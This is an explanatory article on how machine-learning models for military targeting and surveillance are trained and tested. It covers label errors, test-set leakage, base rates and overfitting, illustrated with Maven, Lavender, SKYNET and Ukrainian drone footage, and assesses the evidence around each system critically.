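# Training data and retesting of machine-learning systems used in high-stakes military decisions

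## Which military decisions use machine learning, and how does it learn?

In machine learning, a computer works out how to do a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes in data, such as an aerial photograph, and produces an answer, such as "tank" or "not a tank". Armed forces use models to find objects in images, propose targets for attack, warn of threats and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. An error in any of these tasks can kill civilians or a force's own soldiers, or leave a real attack unnoticed.

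A model's answers depend on its training data, the examples it learned from. Those examples come from particular places, seasons and sensors, and an opponent can try to exploit gaps in them or tamper with them. A model that did well in its developers' tests may therefore do worse a year later or in another country, even if its software has not changed. For this reason, armed forces need to monitor and retest models in service as well as test them before use.

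### The decisions that models inform

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, had counted 378 uses of artificial intelligence (AI) by February 2026. The figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Officials thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The count includes AI of every kind, so it does not show how many of the 378 relate to the use of force.

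GAO surveyed ten of these projects, one from each of ten military services, agencies and other parts of the department. According to an NPR story, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, their tasks include identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, and the teams did not always follow the department's own guidelines. The Azerbaijani news agency Report gives a second-hand account of seven of the ten in *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026). GAO cautioned that the ten projects cannot represent the whole department, but they give an idea of the range.

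Recognising objects in images is the oldest use. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on computer vision since 1976, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force. A typical recognition model draws a box around an object and attaches a label ("truck") and a confidence score. An analyst then decides whether the object is a truck and whether it matters. Among the ten projects, Report describes intelligence bodies that already search satellite images and video for military objects in this way, and a Navy project to put automatic target recognition on uncrewed vessels.

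Software that proposes and ranks targets works at the next step, combining detections with other intelligence, such as intercepted signals, to produce a list of candidates, often in order of priority. Commanders and their staff still have to decide whether each candidate is a lawful target, how many civilians an attack might harm, and whether to attack. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such tool, built on software agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. The speed in the title is a goal, not a test result. According to the report, the Marine Corps is also testing a network of agents meant to help battalions and smaller units make decisions when they have lost contact with higher command, and Cyber Command is developing agents for cyber operations with Johns Hopkins University.

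A system that warns of attack must raise an alarm when something dangerous is present or approaching. The person on watch decides whether to believe the alarm and how to respond, sometimes with very little time. Less public detail is available about these systems than about those used for imagery. The closest examples in Report are a Space Force project to identify threats in orbit, including weapons disguised as debris, and sensors for the Army's planned XM30 infantry fighting vehicle that would find and track enemy drones in real time.

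In a weapon that selects its own target, the model's output goes to the guidance system, and no one has to approve the specific target before the weapon strikes it. People decide beforehand whether, when and where to launch the weapon, and against what type of target. An earlier GAO report, from December 2023, lists operating lethal autonomous weapon systems among the purposes on which the department had spent billions of dollars. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNN's Lyngaas points out in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the directive leaves open what "appropriate" means.

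There is dispute over how much the human decision matters in practice. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Lyngaas writes that the law holds commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A commentary on the defence website War on the Rocks also raises the problem of automation bias, in which people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, especially when it is written in fluent prose with exact coordinates. A person who approves a list of targets without the time or means to check it formally makes the decision but adds little protection against the model's errors.

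### The Maven Smart System in the Iran campaign

The best-known system of this kind grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to detect and identify objects in imagery and video. According to GAO, it is meant to help commands locate objects and to direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir, puts such detections into a workflow that military leaders use to consider possible targets. In a video that Palantir posted in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff had earlier moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and that the whole department now had the software. Both remarks come from a satisfied customer on the supplier's own channel, but other evidence also points to wide use. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help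 Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that by November 2026 a Pentagon task force was building new tools on the system alongside the units that would use them.

US forces relied heavily on machine learning in the 2026 war with Iran. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The commentary also cites Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes over 38 days, and a statement by Project Maven that it had since raised the pace to 5,000 targets in a single day. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command during the 2025 bombing of Iran, said his command had built a system able to "prosecute" (attack or otherwise deal with) more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that his successor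 was using it against Iran.

Some of these numbers count proposed targets, some count strikes, and some give a system's capacity, which is not the same as its average daily output. The 13,000 strikes in 38 days come to about 340 a day. The figures from Kurilla and Project Maven are also claims by people describing their own work. Still, the numbers give a sense of the load on human reviewers. One person checking 1,000 targets in sequence for 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, or 17 seconds if there were 5,000. Commands share the work among many people, so the real time per target depends on how many they assign to it.

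In February a US strike hit an elementary school in Iran. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed. Members of Congress asked whether AI had contributed. When Lyngaas wrote, the Pentagon was still investigating, and it was not clear that AI had played any part.

### How a vehicle detector learns

The usual method for recognising targets is supervised learning, which fits a model to past cases that people have labelled with the correct answers, so that it can predict the answers for new cases. For example, an army could train a model on aerial photographs labelled by whether they contain a military vehicle, then use it to flag new photographs that are likely to contain one.

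Its developers first collect photographs, some with vehicles and some without. Ten thousand might be enough for an exercise, but standard computer-vision models learn from millions, as the National Academies note. People then label each photograph 1 for "vehicle" or 0 for "no vehicle". The fitting process treats these labels as correct, so if a tired labeller marks a shed as a vehicle, it will push the model towards the same mistake.

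Next comes the fitting itself. The model contains a great many adjustable numbers, or weights, which start out at random values. For each photograph the model uses its weights to compute a score *p* between 0 and 1. A formula, the loss, turns the distance between score and label into a penalty. A common choice is −ln(*p*) when the photograph has a vehicle in it and −ln(1 − *p*) when it does not. If the photograph shows a tank, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11, a score of 0.3 costs 1.20, and a score of 0.01, which is confidently wrong, costs 4.61. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

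new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

It repeats this over the whole training set many times, until the loss stops falling by much. Nobody specifies what a vehicle looks like, so the weights may come to respond to the outline of a turret, its shadow, or tracks in the mud nearby, if those features tended to appear with the label "vehicle" in the training photographs.

The trained model gives each photograph a score. The developers choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the system flags every photograph that scores at or above it. They should choose the threshold using labelled photographs set aside for that purpose, and they can change it later without retraining the model.

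Last, testers run the model on an independent test set of photographs that the developers have never had. A model can score well on its training photographs by fitting their accidental details, so those scores are weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. For this reason, the organisers of ImageNet, a public image-recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017, kept the test labels to themselves. The contest also established deep neural networks (models with many layers of weights) as the dominant kind of model. In 2012 one such network, AlexNet, failed to include the right answer among its five best guesses on 15.3 per cent of images, more than ten percentage points better than the runner-up. By 2015 a later network had reduced this error rate to 4.94 per cent, against 5.1 per cent for humans, according to the National Academies. These figures do not carry over to military imagery,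 because test results apply only to cases like those in the test.

Training continues after a system is first fielded. The National Academies describe a cycle in which developers retrain the model with newly collected cases when its performance in the field differs from what they expected. Testers have to evaluate each new version before it goes into service.

A programmer could instead have written the detector as a set of rules, such as flagging any object between six and ten metres long that has straight edges, a metallic reflection and a gun barrel. An inspector can read such rules, and when the detector flags a greenhouse, the programmer can find and correct the rule at fault. But nobody can write rules for every angle, shadow and camouflage net. A learned model copes better with this variety, but its millions of weights contain no readable rule for "vehicle", and deep networks remain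 hard to interpret. The evidence for a model's reliability therefore comes mostly from testing it on cases with known answers.

Large generative models such as Claude learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of documents. They produce open-ended text, whereas a detector gives a score for one fixed question. According to War on the Rocks, they also do many tasks and change every few months, unlike the fixed, single-task systems that the Pentagon has fielded for years.

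### Counting the errors

Suppose the independent test set for the vehicle detector holds 1,000 photographs, of which 100 contain a vehicle and 900 do not. The table gives invented but plausible results for the same model at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False alarms | Non-vehicles correctly passed over | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
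| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 | 95% | 35% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 891 | 50% | 85% | 1% |

Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds. At a threshold of 0.5 it finds 80 of the 100 vehicles, so recall is 80 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are real targets. The model raises 125 alarms and 80 are correct, so precision is 64 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the model flags as targets, here 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent. Precision matters to an analyst who wants to know how likely an alarm is to be real. A villager whose tractor is in the photograph would care more about the false-positive rate, because it measures how often the model flags non-targets such as the tractor.

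Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 finds 15 more vehicles but adds 135 false alarms, nine for every extra vehicle. Raising it to 0.9 removes 36 false alarms but misses 30 more vehicles. The model is the same in all three rows, and moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Improving recall without adding false alarms requires better training, better data or a better sensor.

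The right balance between false alarms and missed detections depends on the decision. A unit that wants warning of incoming drones may accept many false alarms, as long as its soldiers don't start to ignore them. On a list of proposed targets, a false alarm can be a family car, so a commander has reason to demand high precision even if the system misses some enemy vehicles.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, hides this choice. It is 93.5 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 94.1 per cent at 0.9, even though the model misses half the vehicles at the higher threshold. A model that never raised an alarm would reach 90 per cent. A single accuracy figure, such as the 60 per cent that War on the Rocks reports for Maven in 2024, is not enough for a commander to know which kind of error to expect.

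Testers also need to check the model's confidence score. A score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance that the photograph contains a vehicle only if the model is well calibrated, so that about 80 of every 100 photographs with that score contain one. Testers can check this by grouping the test photographs by score and counting how many in each group contain a vehicle. Precision depends on the mix of photographs in the test. It falls where vehicles appear in fewer than one photograph in ten, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

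## What must the training data contain?

The training data must resemble the inputs the system will receive in use, and its labels must be correct. The National Academies call a dataset sound if every item in it is a legitimate example of what the system will receive, and complete if the items cover everything the system could receive. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because conditions change constantly and nobody can collect data on events that have not happened yet.

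The US Navy engineer Nagy (2021) points out in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior* that training data is also unfamiliar to the people who buy weapons. He wants them to measure the data directly, because tests of a model's output reveal little about what its training set left out. Nagy developed his measures on a mock acquisition programme, so they are proposals with no record yet on a fielded weapon.

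### Coverage, look-alikes, origin and age

A model learns nothing about conditions missing from its training examples. A detector trained on vehicles parked on dry summer ground may miss the same vehicles in snow. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, lists what a good test set should vary, and the same list applies to training data. It includes the size, colour and material of the targets, the position and sensitivity of the sensor, and the background clutter, time of day and weather.

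Five kinds of terrain, four seasons, three times of day, three sensors, four viewing angles and twenty types of vehicle make 14,400 combinations of conditions. A set of 10,000 photographs would miss at least 4,400 of them, and in practice far more, because most photographs come from places where aircraft already fly. The model does not need an example of every combination, since some of what it learns about a tank in summer will help it recognize one in winter. To find out how much this helps, Brown and colleagues suggest measuring performance separately on parts of the test set, such as night images or images from a single sensor.

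The training set should also include faulty inputs. Nagy mentions broken communication links, sensor malfunctions and mistakes in data entry. A model trained only on clean, complete records may give a confident answer to a record with half its fields missing.

The set also needs many non-targets that look like targets. For the vehicle detector, it would include tractors, excavators and fuel lorries as well as empty fields. If every large object with straight edges in the training photographs is a military vehicle, the model can reach a low loss by flagging them all. A test set with the same gap will hide the fault. Suppose that 850 of the 900 non-targets in the earlier test were empty fields and 50 were farm vehicles, and that the 45 false alarms fell on 20 fields and 25 farm vehicles. The overall false-positive rate is 5 per cent, but the model flagged half of the farm vehicles.

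Developers should record which sensor took each image, where and when, and who labelled it. If they later discover that one team of labellers confused two types of launcher, they can use this record to find and correct that team's labels. Without it, they must recheck the whole set or leave the errors in. The record also makes deliberate tampering easier to trace.

Data also goes out of date as armies repaint their vehicles, weld cages over turrets to stop drones and capture each other's equipment. Human Rights Watch (2024) found old military data, though not training data, in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. It appeared to be operational data on each of the 620 blocks the military had divided Gaza into, and the population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but anyone who used it to estimate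 how many civilians were in a block would have started from the wrong number.

### How labels go wrong

An army can reliably label photographs of its own tanks on a training range, but usually nobody can inspect an enemy's vehicles to check their labels. A labeller may see a blurred shape under a net and write "launcher", with no later evidence to confirm or correct the label. Even a strike may not settle the question, because the wreck lies in enemy territory and the unit that attacked it may report only what it believed it was attacking. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes supervised learning as learning from "ground-truth labels", but in these cases the label records only the labeller's opinion.

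A model trained on opinions learns to predict them, including the mistaken ones. The loss formula from the previous section explains why. Take a group of photographs that look nearly alike to the model, and let *q* be the share that the labellers marked "vehicle". The average loss for a score *p* is

−*q* ln(*p*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Suppose analysts wrongly marked 70 per cent of the farm lorries under nets as military vehicles. A well-fitted model will give such lorries a score of about 0.7, and more labels from the same analysts will only bring it closer to that number. With a threshold of 0.5, the model will then flag practically all of these lorries, although the analysts were wrong about only 70 per cent of them.

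Scattered labelling mistakes do less damage. If labellers carelessly mark one in ten clear photographs of tanks as "no vehicle", the model's score for a clear tank settles near 0.9, and the model still flags it.

Wrong labels in the test set distort the test results. The table shows the vehicle detector at a threshold of 0.5, assuming that 100 of the 1,000 test labels are wrong. In the middle column, the wrong labels are on a random tenth of the photographs with vehicles and a random tenth of those without. In the last column, the labellers made the same 65 mistakes as the model and also wrote "vehicle" on 35 photographs that the model had correctly classified as having no vehicle.

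| Measure | All labels correct | 100 labels wrong at random | 100 labels wrong, including all the model's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 84.8% | 96.5% |
| Recall | 80% | 42.5% | 78.1% |
| Precision | 64% | 61.2% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5.9% | 0% |

For random errors there is a simple formula. If the true accuracy is *a* and the share of wrong labels is *e*, then

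measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Here the model would score 0.935 × 0.9 + 0.065 × 0.1 = 0.848, and even a perfect model would score only 0.9. Measured recall falls most, because vehicles are rare. The random errors put the label "vehicle" on 90 photographs without one, while 90 photographs of real vehicles keep their correct label. The model therefore appears to miss nearly all of the 90 mislabelled "vehicles".

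Mistakes shared by the training and test sets instead make a model look better than it is. The model in the last column appears never to raise a false alarm, although 45 of its 125 alarms are false. This is a risk when the same analysts, with the same habits, label both sets.

Testers can check a random sample of the test labels against better evidence, such as a closer photograph or a report from someone on the ground. Having two people label each photograph independently catches slips, but not an error that both were taught. Removing the cases that nobody can settle makes the labels cleaner but the test too easy, since those cases are often the hardest.

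### Keeping the test separate

An independent test set uses up data that could have gone into training. Brown and colleagues write that because military data is costly to collect, programmes are tempted to train on all of it, and that in many cases the defence community had not followed the good practice of the wider field.

The training set should exclude near-copies of the test cases as well as exact copies. A drone camera that records 25 frames a second takes 250 pictures of the same lorry in ten seconds. If developers randomly assign 80 per cent of the frames to training and 20 per cent to testing, about 96 per cent of test frames will have an adjacent frame in the training set. The model can then score well by recognising that particular lorry in that field. To prevent this, developers should assign whole flights to one set or the other, and preferably whole places and periods.

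The Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems (*DoD Manual 5000.101*, effective 9 December 2024) distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Purpose | Content | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning its settings | Drawn from the same population as the training data | Developers and testers |
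| Test | Finding the capabilities and limits of the trained model | May come from the same population as the training and validation data | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance | No item in common with the other three; familiar and unfamiliar conditions, with room for erroneous inputs | Testers, but not developers |

Testers are allowed to see all the data, so that they can compare their own cases with the ones the model learned from, but developers are not allowed to see the independent test set. Developers have a strong interest in passing, and if they knew the test cases, they could choose a model that had memorised the answers over one that would work better in the field. The manual makes the testing organisations responsible for withholding this data, together with a "trusted agent" whom the programme appoints to help develop and maintain the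 test sets. Under the manual, the independent test set is also expected to grow over time. This matters when a model is tested repeatedly, because developers learn a little about a hidden test from each result.

The rule that the training and test sets must have no item in common does not by itself exclude near-duplicates. Two neighbouring frames from one film are different items, so a programme could put one in the training set and the other in the independent test set and still meet the rule's wording. Another clause offers some protection because it suggests measuring how similar the test data is to the training data as one way to judge whether a test was adequate.

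The manual also calls for a programme's test strategy to include data cards and model cards. A data card describes a dataset: its sources, how people collected and labelled it, its intended use, and the decisions that affect how models trained on it perform. A model card describes the trained model, including its intended uses and its measured performance in a range of relevant conditions. A commander who planned to move the vehicle detector from a desert to a forest could use the data card to check whether the training data included any forests, and the model card to check how the detector had performed in them. The cards need enough detail to be useful. The commander would learn very little from "labelled by trained analysts" if the data card didn't also give the share of labels that someone had confirmed.

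### What synthetic data can add

Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic data. They may alter real photographs, for instance by rotating them or adding fog, or simulate whole scenes. The National Academies describe this as a cycle in which developers find a gap in what the model has learned, add data to fill it and train again.

Simulation is most useful for conditions that are rare, dangerous or have not happened yet, such as the launch of a missile that an opponent has paraded but never fired. A simulator can also produce images of a tank from a thousand angles in an afternoon, and labeling them correctly takes almost no extra work because the object in each image was specified in advance.

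Synthetic data cannot supply facts that its makers do not have. If they guess wrongly how a missile looks to an infrared sensor, the model will learn the wrong guess, even from a thousand correctly labelled examples. Rotated copies of one photograph still show only one vehicle. Developers also have to know about a gap in the data before they can fill it, and the National Academies warn that finding the gaps can be very hard.

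The same limits apply to testing. The manual allows synthetic data in the independent test set as well as in training, and requires test plans to state clearly which data is synthetic. If the same simulator produced both the training and the test images, a high score may show only that the model has learned patterns specific to the simulator. Testers therefore need to report results on real and synthetic cases separately.

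### Lavender and the definition of a militant

Labels are harder still to confirm when they describe people. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports that Lavender, an Israeli military system, rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to be a militant. +972 Magazine and Local Call published the investigation, which relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, reproduces the text.

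The officers said that the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The examples labelled as militants included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. He thought this made the system more likely to pick out civilians, because it had learned to treat a civil defence worker's pattern of communication as a sign of militancy. If he is right, the team's definition was too broad, and the error could occur even if the labellers read all the evidence correctly.

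Human Rights Watch found technical support for part of this account. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. The organisation believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, a method for training a model when only some of the positives have labels. The unlabelled group then contains both civilians and undiscovered militants, and the model has no confirmed civilians to learn from.

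The method works well only under the strong assumption that the militants already identified are a fair sample of the rest. If that holds and the military has identified a fraction *c* of all militants, a model trained to separate the identified people from everyone else will give each person a score of about *c* times the true probability of being a militant. The scores will rank people correctly, although a score of 80 will not mean an 80 per cent chance. But a senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The known militants were therefore probably a poor sample of the junior ones the army now wanted to find.

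According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found the system 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. At its peak, B. said, the system marked 37,000 people. If the 90 per cent figure held for all of them, about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

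There are reasons to doubt that it did. The staff checked only people whom the system had already selected, so their figure measures precision, which usually falls when the threshold is lowered. B. said that the army used a lower threshold for attacks on days when it didn't have enough targets. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. If the staff shared the trainers' loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct answer, as in the last column of the table above.

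The Israeli military disputes this account. In 2024 it said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It described its systems as aids for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target was legitimate. Abraham's sources said in practice they checked only whether the person was male, and B. said this check took 20 seconds.

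The argument resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. The Israeli military (IDF) replied that nobody could verify the anonymous witnesses' identities. The filmmakers say that they verified them and that editors at the Guardian, which produced the film, could examine the evidence behind it, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026). Abraham worked on both the article and the film, so the film is not fully independent confirmation of the article.

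In a ten-page response published on 1 October, the military called Lavender "a database that assists intelligence analysts", as quoted in JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, and denied that AI had ever selected targets independently. According to David Israel's summary in *Israeli military rejects documentary's claims of deliberate civilian targeting* (2026), the military said that Lavender helps researchers identify and prioritise potential targets but does not approve them. If that summary is accurate, the response is hard to reconcile with the 2024 denial.

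Lavender's existence is therefore no longer in dispute, and its method is fairly well supported. The contents of its training set and the 90 per cent figure still rest on anonymous testimony. The military's statements quoted here cover what officers did with the system's output, but not who counted as a positive example. The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak argued in a June 2026 paper that the use of Lavender violates international humanitarian law. In an interview about the paper, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak said the system starts from only "a few actually confirmed cases". He cited journalists' investigations for the data behind it, so the interview adds little new evidence about the labels.

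### Battlefield footage from Ukraine

Ukraine's problem is instead that it has more video than people can label. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of it since 2022, according to its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev. One person would need 228 years to watch it all without a break.

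The footage is real, the origin of much of it is known, and it shows how vehicles, camouflage and tactics have changed during the war. Some of it also helps to confirm labels, for example when a second drone films a burning vehicle from close up. But the footage is less varied than its length suggests, since a drone that hovers over one trench for 20 minutes at 25 frames a second records 30,000 frames of nearly the same scene. Most of it also shows one theatre of war through the cameras of small drones. A model trained on it may recognise Russian armour in Ukrainian fields very well and still do badly with another army's vehicles in a desert, or with satellite images. And because crews fly to find and attack the enemy, tractors and delivery vans may be the hardest examples to find in the archive.

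## Can a model be trained when past cases are few?

Ukraine has more footage than it can label, but some of the most serious military decisions have almost no past cases to train on. They include deciding whether a nuclear attack is under way, whether a state is about to invade its neighbour, and whether one person among millions is a combatant. Developers can nearly always fit a model to a few cases, but making it work on the next case, or finding out whether it will, is much harder.

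### How a model memorises

An army might have photographs of seven launchers of a new type and 100,000 photographs of other things. A model that never flagged a launcher would be right 99.993 per cent of the time. To keep a model from learning to ignore the launchers, developers usually give each one more weight in the loss or show it to the model many times. The model then has to find something that distinguishes the seven launchers from everything else.

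A flexible model will find something even if there is nothing to find. Suppose it can compute 10,000 yes-or-no features of a photograph, such as whether the top left corner is bright. Suppose also that none of these features has anything to do with launchers, and that each is present in a random half of all photographs. The chance that all seven launcher photographs agree on a given feature, by all having it or all lacking it, is

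2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/64

so about 156 of the 10,000 features will agree by luck. A rule that combines any 17 of these will accept all seven launchers and only one in 131,072 of the other photographs, which is less than one in the whole training set. The rule looks almost perfect. But it will also accept only one in 131,072 new launchers, because nothing in it has to do with launchers.

This is overfitting, and Brown and colleagues warn that efforts to reduce error on the training set can increase error on new cases. In practice some features are useful, but seven examples are too few to distinguish them from the 156 coincidences. With 20 launchers instead of seven, the expected number of coincidences among the 10,000 features falls to 0.02.

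If the test includes the seven training photographs, the measured recall will be 100 per cent. With so few positives, developers often use cross-validation instead, in which they repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest. Here they could train on six launchers, test on the seventh, and repeat this until each launcher has been the test case once. This would show that the rule is useless, but it would measure recall only coarsely, because each launcher found or missed changes the result by 14 percentage points.

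Cross-validation also assumes that the cases are independent. DST Group, the Australian defence department's research arm, points out that the method cannot detect when this assumption fails and may then give an unrealistically optimistic result. If all seven launchers drove past the same camera in one parade, a model trained on six of them has learned the street, the light and the fresh paint that also appear in the seventh photograph.

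Research on civil wars, which are also rare, shows that experts make mistakes of this kind. Political scientists there had moved towards judging models by how well they predict cases outside the training data, which is sound in principle. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, a case study of this research, found errors in how scholars had applied machine learning, and the scholars' findings no longer held once the errors were fixed.

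### Rare targets and false alarms

A model that has learned to recognise launchers can still produce mostly false alarms if launchers are rare. Suppose it examines 100,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers, with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It finds 90 launchers but also wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 other objects. Its precision, the share of flagged objects that are launchers, is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8 per cent.

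In general, if *r* is recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, meaning the share of all objects that are targets, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The next table applies this to one model, with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent in every row.

| Base rate | Targets per 100,000 objects | Targets found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
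| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of targets than the real world does, because testers need enough targets to measure recall. If a model has 83 per cent precision in a test where one object in ten is a target, and a commander then uses it where only one in a hundred is, more than two in three alarms will be false. To reach even 50 per cent precision where one object in a thousand is a target, the model would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09 per cent.

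Users can improve precision without a better model by searching a smaller group in which targets are more common. *Data Mining for Terrorists Doesn't Work* (2008), a page on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, describes a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people and misses 1 per cent of terrorists. Among the 1,000 contacts of a known terrorist, one of whom is also a terrorist, it picks out that person and about ten innocent people, which gives investigators a reasonable start. If the same test is used to find 100 terrorists among 300 million Americans, it flags three million innocent people, or about 30,000 for each terrorist.

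Users can also confirm detections with a second sensor. If two detectors each have a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, and their errors are independent, both will flag 81 of the 100 launchers in the last row of the table and only about 40 other objects. Precision rises from 4 to 67 per cent, but the pair misses nine more launchers than one detector would. The gain in precision disappears if both detectors make the same mistakes, for example because they learned from the same photographs.

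### SKYNET and the seven couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced both problems, few positives and a low base rate, when it looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The evidence comes from The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of NSA slides dated 5 June 2012 and leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The analysts wanted to know whether they could use a few couriers' phones to find others that people used in similar ways. They measured 80 features of calling and travel behaviour for about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan.

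The analysts had seven known positives, each a pair of a phone number and a subscriber identity, so the seven pairs may have belonged to fewer than seven people. They used 100,000 random Pakistani phones as negatives, assuming that none belonged to a courier. They held out each positive in turn, trained on the remaining data and checked how high the held-out one scored. The best method was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data.

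To get more positives, the analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers they found and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The table shows the results as the NSA reported them. "Tasked" phones are those the agency had already selected for surveillance.

| Method | False-positive rate when half the couriers are missed | Tasked phones in the top 500 of 55 million | Tasked phones in the top 100 |
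|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Similarity to the average courier, all features | 20% | not reported | not reported |
| Random forest, seven known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with the added numbers | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

At these rates, a model applied to 55 million people would wrongly flag about 99,000 of them (0.18 per cent) or 4,400 (0.008 per cent). Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, a model that found half of them would have a precision of about 10 per cent at the lower rate and 0.5 per cent at the higher one. The lower rate is uncertain because it is based on only eight of the 100,000 random phones.

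In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published a critique of the programme. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes the critique's main expert, Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, as saying that if the NSA used the same records for training and testing, its assessment was "completely bullshit". The slides describe holding out each known courier, but they leave open whether the analysts also kept the random phones used for training apart from those used to count false alarms. If they did not, the forest had already been trained on those phones as negatives, and the true rate of false alarms would be higher than the measured one.

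Ball made a milder criticism in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, calling the random forest a good algorithm but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. The slides support this better than the charge of reused records. Seven phones are very few, and the analysts' chart of the 80 features shows the couriers' phones clustering together, so the held-out phone may have closely resembled the others. The added numbers also make the training partly circular, because the analysts chose them partly for their travel patterns and the model would learn to find the kind of patterns the analysts already found interesting.

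The 21 tasked phones near the top of the ranking are better evidence, since that is about 33 times as many as chance would give. But a tasked phone belongs to someone the agency already suspected, who may not be a courier, and some of these phones may have been among the added training examples. The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the NSA listed as a member of al-Qaeda. According to Nextgov, he often travelled to conflict areas to report. A journalist who does that will have a travel record much like a courier's.

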